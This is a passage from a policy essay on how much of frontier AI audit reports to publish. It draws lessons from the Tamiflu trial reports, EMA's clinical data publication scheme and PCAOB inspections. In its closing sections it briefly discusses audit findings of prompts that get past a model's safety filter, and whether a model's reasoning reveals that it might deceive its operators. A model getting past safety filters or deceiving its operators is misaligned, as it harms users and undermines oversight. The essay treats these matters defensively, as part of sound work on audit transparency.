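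The contract should specify what the free summary will contain before anyone sets a subscription price. It should also require the auditor to announce every withdrawn conclusion publicly on the day it tells subscribers, because non-subscribers may be relying on that conclusion too. Subscribers would be paying for the detailed reasons and the new test data. Once a conclusion has lapsed, the host could give all approved researchers free access to that part of the report, except for anything still dangerous. Few people would pay for outdated findings, but researchers could use them to check how good the auditor's judgement had been.

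## What wider readership gains and what it costs

Pre-negotiated, bundled and subscription access all take money and effort. They are worthwhile only if wider readership improves audits or informs the public, and does more good than harm.

The case for openness is that auditors make mistakes, and the people a dangerous model could hurt have no say in the audit contract. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Additional readers could find errors, compare developers and publicly disagree with the auditor. An auditor who expects other specialists to check the scoring also has more reason to be careful.

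The case for confidentiality is that nobody can take back a published report, and criminals and competitors will read it. Most frontier audits are also voluntary, so a developer that regrets one can refuse the next. The public benefits more from a private audit that leads a developer to fix a dangerous flaw than from a published one in which the auditors avoided looking for it.

### What the full Tamiflu reports revealed

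Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu (oseltamivir), a drug from the Swiss company Roche. The US health department said the drug would save lives and reduce hospital admissions. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most claims of this kind to a single 2003 analysis that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

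Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, had relied on that analysis in a 2006 review. When its reviewers began an update in 2009, they asked Roche for the full trial reports, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages each. In December Roche publicly promised the ten reports "within the coming days", but it sent only parts of them, about 3,200 pages. The reviewers did not immediately realise that anything was missing. Between October 2009 and April 2011, Roche gave various reasons for not sharing the full reports:

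- another group was already doing a similar analysis
- the reviewers would not sign a confidentiality agreement
- some of them lacked independence and objectivity
- they already had all the detail they needed
- assessing drugs in detail was a job for regulators.

The agreement would have kept both the data and its own existence secret. The reviewers refused to sign because they wanted to assess the trials openly. In April 2013, about three and a half years after the reviewers first asked, Roche offered edited reports on all 74 of its Tamiflu trials (Cohen, 2013, *Roche offers researchers access to all Tamiflu trials*).

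The new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), used 107 full reports. It analysed 46 trials with about 24,000 participants, 20 of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug, zanamivir. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3 but had no significant effect on hospital admissions. It caused about one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated. The 2006 review had reported that Tamiflu reduced complications, but the reviewers now concluded that the treatment trials could not settle the question.

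The pneumonia result shows why the detail mattered. Tamiflu appeared to prevent one case for every 100 people treated, but the cases were self-reported and unverified. In the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not significant. Readers of a short summary might have learned only that there were fewer cases of pneumonia. A claim in an AI audit that a model "rarely" misbehaves is just as hard to interpret without the scoring rule.

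Access to the full reports let specialists argue over the same evidence, but it did not end their disagreement about what it meant. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* points out that the reviewers analysed everyone in the trials, including people who turned out not to have flu. A Roche-funded analysis found a benefit only in patients with a laboratory-confirmed infection. A later analysis of placebo-controlled trials, in *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, also found no clear effect on hospital admissions, but its estimate was compatible with anything from 61% fewer admissions to 17% more.

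The Tamiflu case also shows the risk of relying on a regulator as the only outside reader. The US Food and Drug Administration concluded that Roche had not shown that the drug reduced complications. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, said it did reduce them. According to Doshi and colleagues, the EMA lacked the full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never explicitly asked for them.

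People remember Tamiflu because the full reports changed so much, so we can't tell from that case how often that happens. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* gives a broader comparison, based on 16 drug assessments by a German institute. Full trial reports had complete information on 90% of the items the institute looked for, such as how a trial assigned patients to treatments, compared with 46% for journal articles. More information doesn't necessarily change the conclusion, though. Siebert and colleagues reanalysed ten drug trials and reached the original conclusion each time.

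The finding about missing detail probably applies to AI too, because audit summaries leave out similar details, such as definitions and scoring rules. The delay would do more harm in AI, because few people would still be using a frontier model after that long, whereas doctors were still prescribing Tamiflu in 2014.

### The European Medicines Agency's experience

In October 2016 EMA began publishing the clinical reports that companies submit with their applications, without waiting for a request. The company proposes redactions and justifies them, and EMA decides which to accept. Readers get the reports for free, under terms that forbid them from trying to identify patients.

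EMA's *Clinical data publication (Policy 0070) report Oct 2016-Oct 2017* (2018) covers the scheme's first year, when the agency published more than 1.3 million pages about 50 medicines. EMA says the site had 3,641 users, who downloaded documents 80,537 times.

Many of those users probably worked in the industry. Of the 131 people who answered a survey about the site, 62% had ties to drug companies and 14% were academic or scientific researchers. Industry readers said they used the reports to check EMA's requirements, compare their own work with that of other companies and keep up with competitors. Answering the survey was voluntary, so the percentages are rough. They still suggest that full publication could benefit competitors more than independent researchers, who might do nearly as well with controlled access.

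EMA's report describes a lot of work but gives no cost in euros. The agency contacted companies six months before their documents were due and offered individual help to first-time applicants. Even so, 14 of the first 54 submissions failed the initial check, and 19 had problems in the final version. EMA also missed its target of publishing within 60 days of a drug's approval and blamed limited resources.

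The scheme was vulnerable when the agency had other priorities. EMA suspended most publication at the end of 2018 because it was moving from London to the Netherlands, and the COVID-19 pandemic prolonged the interruption. It resumed publishing reports on new non-COVID medicines in 2023. In 2025 it published 5,370 documents, according to its *Key figures in 2025*.

If six frontier developers each had ten 140-page audit reports a year, the total would be 8,400 pages, less than 1% of what EMA published in its first year. Each page might take longer to check, though, because deciding whether a paragraph reveals a training method is harder than removing a patient's age. EMA also has leverage that a voluntary host would lack, because drug companies need its approval to sell their products across the EU.

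### Could a published report help attackers?

Medicine offers little evidence on this question, because trial reports are of little use to someone who wants to cause harm. Software security is a closer comparison. Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found in 2006 that attacks jumped after software companies patched previously unknown flaws, presumably because the patches revealed the flaws to attackers. But in 2010 Arora, Telang and two other colleagues found that disclosure also made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

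AI audits may be riskier to publish than reports of software flaws. Retraining a model may make a harmful answer rarer without eliminating it. An attack on one model also sometimes works on others, so a developer could fix its own model and publish the attack while other companies' models were still vulnerable.

Only part of an audit report carries this kind of risk. If an auditor reports that a safety filter failed in 12 of 200 attempts, attackers learn that the filter is worth testing, but printing the 12 successful prompts would also show them how to get past it. An opinion article in Financial Express similarly argues that evaluators shouldn't publish a manual for misuse, but that protecting technical details is different from protecting a company from embarrassment.

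Redaction mistakes are another danger. In 2017 EMA published a company's document with a redaction that readers could see through. A member of the public reported it the next day, and EMA took the document down within hours. The agency judged the risk to patients negligible, but a day would be long enough for someone to copy a working cyberattack from an AI audit report. This is another reason to put dangerous material in a separate annex from the start.

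### How much of a report is a trade secret?

In the first year of EMA's scheme, companies made 454 claims that something in their documents was commercially confidential. EMA accepted 24% of them. It most often rejected a claim because the company hadn't justified it well enough or because the information was already public. EMA accepted redactions for commercial reasons on only 134 pages, about 0.01% of the total. EMA reports that companies made such claims in 7 of the 46 applications whose documents it published in 2022, and that it accepted claims in three.

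EMA's *Clinical data publication* states that clinical data are generally not commercially confidential, with limited exceptions. Citeline's *Big Win For EMA On Transparency* reports that the EU's top court has also held that the law does not presume clinical study reports to be confidential. A company therefore has to explain why a particular passage should stay secret.

These figures suggest that companies claim much more confidentiality than they can justify. If the companies had made the final decision, most of the rejected redactions would presumably have stayed.

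But frontier audits probably contain a larger share of real secrets than the documents EMA's scheme covers. The scheme includes only the clinical part of an application, which leaves out most manufacturing details. An audit of an AI developer might describe a training method behind the company's main advantage over competitors. The drug industry's answers to EMA's survey show that competitors do read each other's documents.

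However, disclosures that hurt the developer may benefit the public. A competitor that learns why a safeguard failed can protect its own users. A good redaction rule would keep that kind of information but remove details of cheaper training methods, because disclosing them would take away an advantage that the developer paid for.

### Would developers refuse audits, or auditors hold back?

METR and Redwood have acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers influenced how they wrote up an investigation at OpenAI. US financial regulation provides a partial test of how secrecy might help. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, inspects the accounting firms that audit listed companies. In this comparison, the accounting firm corresponds to an AI developer, and the PCAOB corresponds to the developer's auditor.

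When the PCAOB issues an inspection report, it publishes its findings on individual audits but initially withholds any criticisms of the firm's quality controls, such as how the firm trains and supervises its staff. PCAOB's *Remediation* explains that the public sees these criticisms only if the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the PCAOB to withhold criticisms that a firm has addressed in time.

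The accounting researcher Albert Nagy found in 2014 that audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published criticisms of their quality controls. Firms therefore have a strong reason to fix problems within the year, but also a reason to hide them from inspectors.

The threat of publication doesn't always work. In 2011 the PCAOB published its criticisms of Deloitte, one of the four largest firms, more than three years after it issued the inspection report. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the board said it spends considerable time and resources judging whether the largest firms have made enough progress. Later, Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* reported another round of published criticisms. Grant Thornton replied that it was updating its policies, training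 and controls. Publication at least produced a public response, which the Belfer Center team couldn't find for most of the significant risks in its collection of AI evaluations.

This evidence doesn't show whether a year of secrecy makes firms or inspectors more frank. To find out, researchers would need to compare the criticisms that firms addressed in time with those they didn't, but the PCAOB never publishes the first group. An AI scheme with the same rule would be just as hard to evaluate.

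The PCAOB's experience also can't show whether publication would make AI developers refuse audits, because accounting firms must accept inspections to audit listed companies. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms had left the market after the 2002 law, and that these tended to be worse than the firms that stayed. But the law changed much besides inspections, so publication may have had little to do with their leaving. Companies that lost their auditor could also hire a better one, whereas an AI developer that refuses an audit can keep selling the same model while the public knows less about it.

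The fear that developers will refuse audits is therefore a good argument for caution while audits are voluntary. It will be weaker in Illinois from 2028, when large developers will have to hire an auditor. The fear that staff and auditors will be less candid applies even to compulsory audits, and the PCAOB's record neither confirms it nor rules it out.

PCAOB inspections also show how little readers can learn from findings without knowing the method behind them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the deficiencies that inspectors found at the four largest firms between 2024 and 2025. It puts the odds of a fall that large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The firms may have improved, but the PCAOB may instead have changed its methods or become more lenient. If an AI auditor reported half as many problems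 as the year before, readers of a short summary would likewise struggle to tell whether the developer had improved or the audit had changed.

### Different remedies for different risks

Suppose an audit report contains a prompt that gets past a model's cyber safety filter, a description of how the developer trained the filter, and a finding that managers ignored two warnings about it. The developer might call all three sensitive and ask to have them removed.

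When an audit finds a prompt that gets past a model's filter, the best remedy is to delay publication. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The auditor could also wait 90 days, then report that the filter had failed and how often. If the prompt also works on other companies' models, the auditor should leave out the exact wording even after 90 days. The deadline shouldn't depend on whether the developer has fixed the flaw, because a slow developer could then keep the failure secret indefinitely.

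Delaying the report is less useful for protecting the training method, which might remain valuable to competitors past the time researchers need it. The auditor should instead remove the technical detail. The auditor could write that the developer trained the filter on examples of known attacks, without describing how the developer made or selected them.

A neutral judge should decide how much detail to remove from audit reports, because companies in EMA's scheme asked for far more redactions than they could justify. The judge would need the full text, a written reason for each redaction and a deadline. The judge would also need secure funding, because EMA's scheme often ran short of staff or stopped. Financial Express suggests using an independent reviewer with security expertise, and recording the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement.

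The finding about the managers should stay in the report because it reveals neither an attack nor a trade secret. The auditor can protect the employees who gave the warnings by leaving out their names and job titles. The developer should have a chance to correct errors and publish a reply. Under a rule like the PCAOB's, the finding would stay secret if the managers changed their behavior within a year. That would be a poor rule for frontier AI, because a year is a long time in the life of a model, and other developers could learn from a problem that this one had solved. It would be better to give the developer a few months and then publish the problem along with whatever the developer had done about it.

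A developer could still refuse to be audited at all. Laws can prevent that, and so can insurers or large customers who insist on seeing an audit.

### When the secret is also the evidence

Removing technical detail doesn't work if readers need that detail to judge the conclusion. In medicine, the redactions EMA accepted about a drug's make-up usually protected the exact quantities of its ingredients. A company could use similar arguments to keep a placebo's ingredients secret. But Jefferson and colleagues found that the placebos in the flu trials may have contained active substances, which could have distorted the results. A reader who couldn't see what was in the placebo would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

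An auditor might conclude that a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to what it will do, mainly on the evidence that the developer never rewarded the model for the content of that reasoning during training. A researcher who doubts this conclusion would need to know how the reward system worked, but the exact system is a valuable secret.

The judge could first look for a less detailed statement that still supports the conclusion. "No reward depended on the content of the reasoning" reveals much less than the formulas do. But that statement could be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. A reward for good final answers, for instance, might indirectly affect the reasoning that led to them. To check, approved researchers could read the formulas in a secure room and publish only whether they agreed with the auditor.

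The judge should sometimes allow publication even when it hurts the developer. EMA cited the public interest among its reasons for rejecting 57 of the companies' claims. A judge of AI audits could ask how serious the possible harm from the model is, how much the passage would change a reader's view of that harm, and how much competitors would gain. The case for publishing a detail is much stronger if it shows whether a model is likely to deceive its operators than if it explains a slightly better test score.

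If the judge decides that the evidence must stay secret, an auditor with a reassuring conclusion should say that it rests on evidence outsiders can't check, and readers should give it less weight. An auditor with an alarming conclusion should publish it without the evidence. Readers may doubt a warning when they can't see the evidence for it, but a developer that considers the warning unfair can release the evidence itself.
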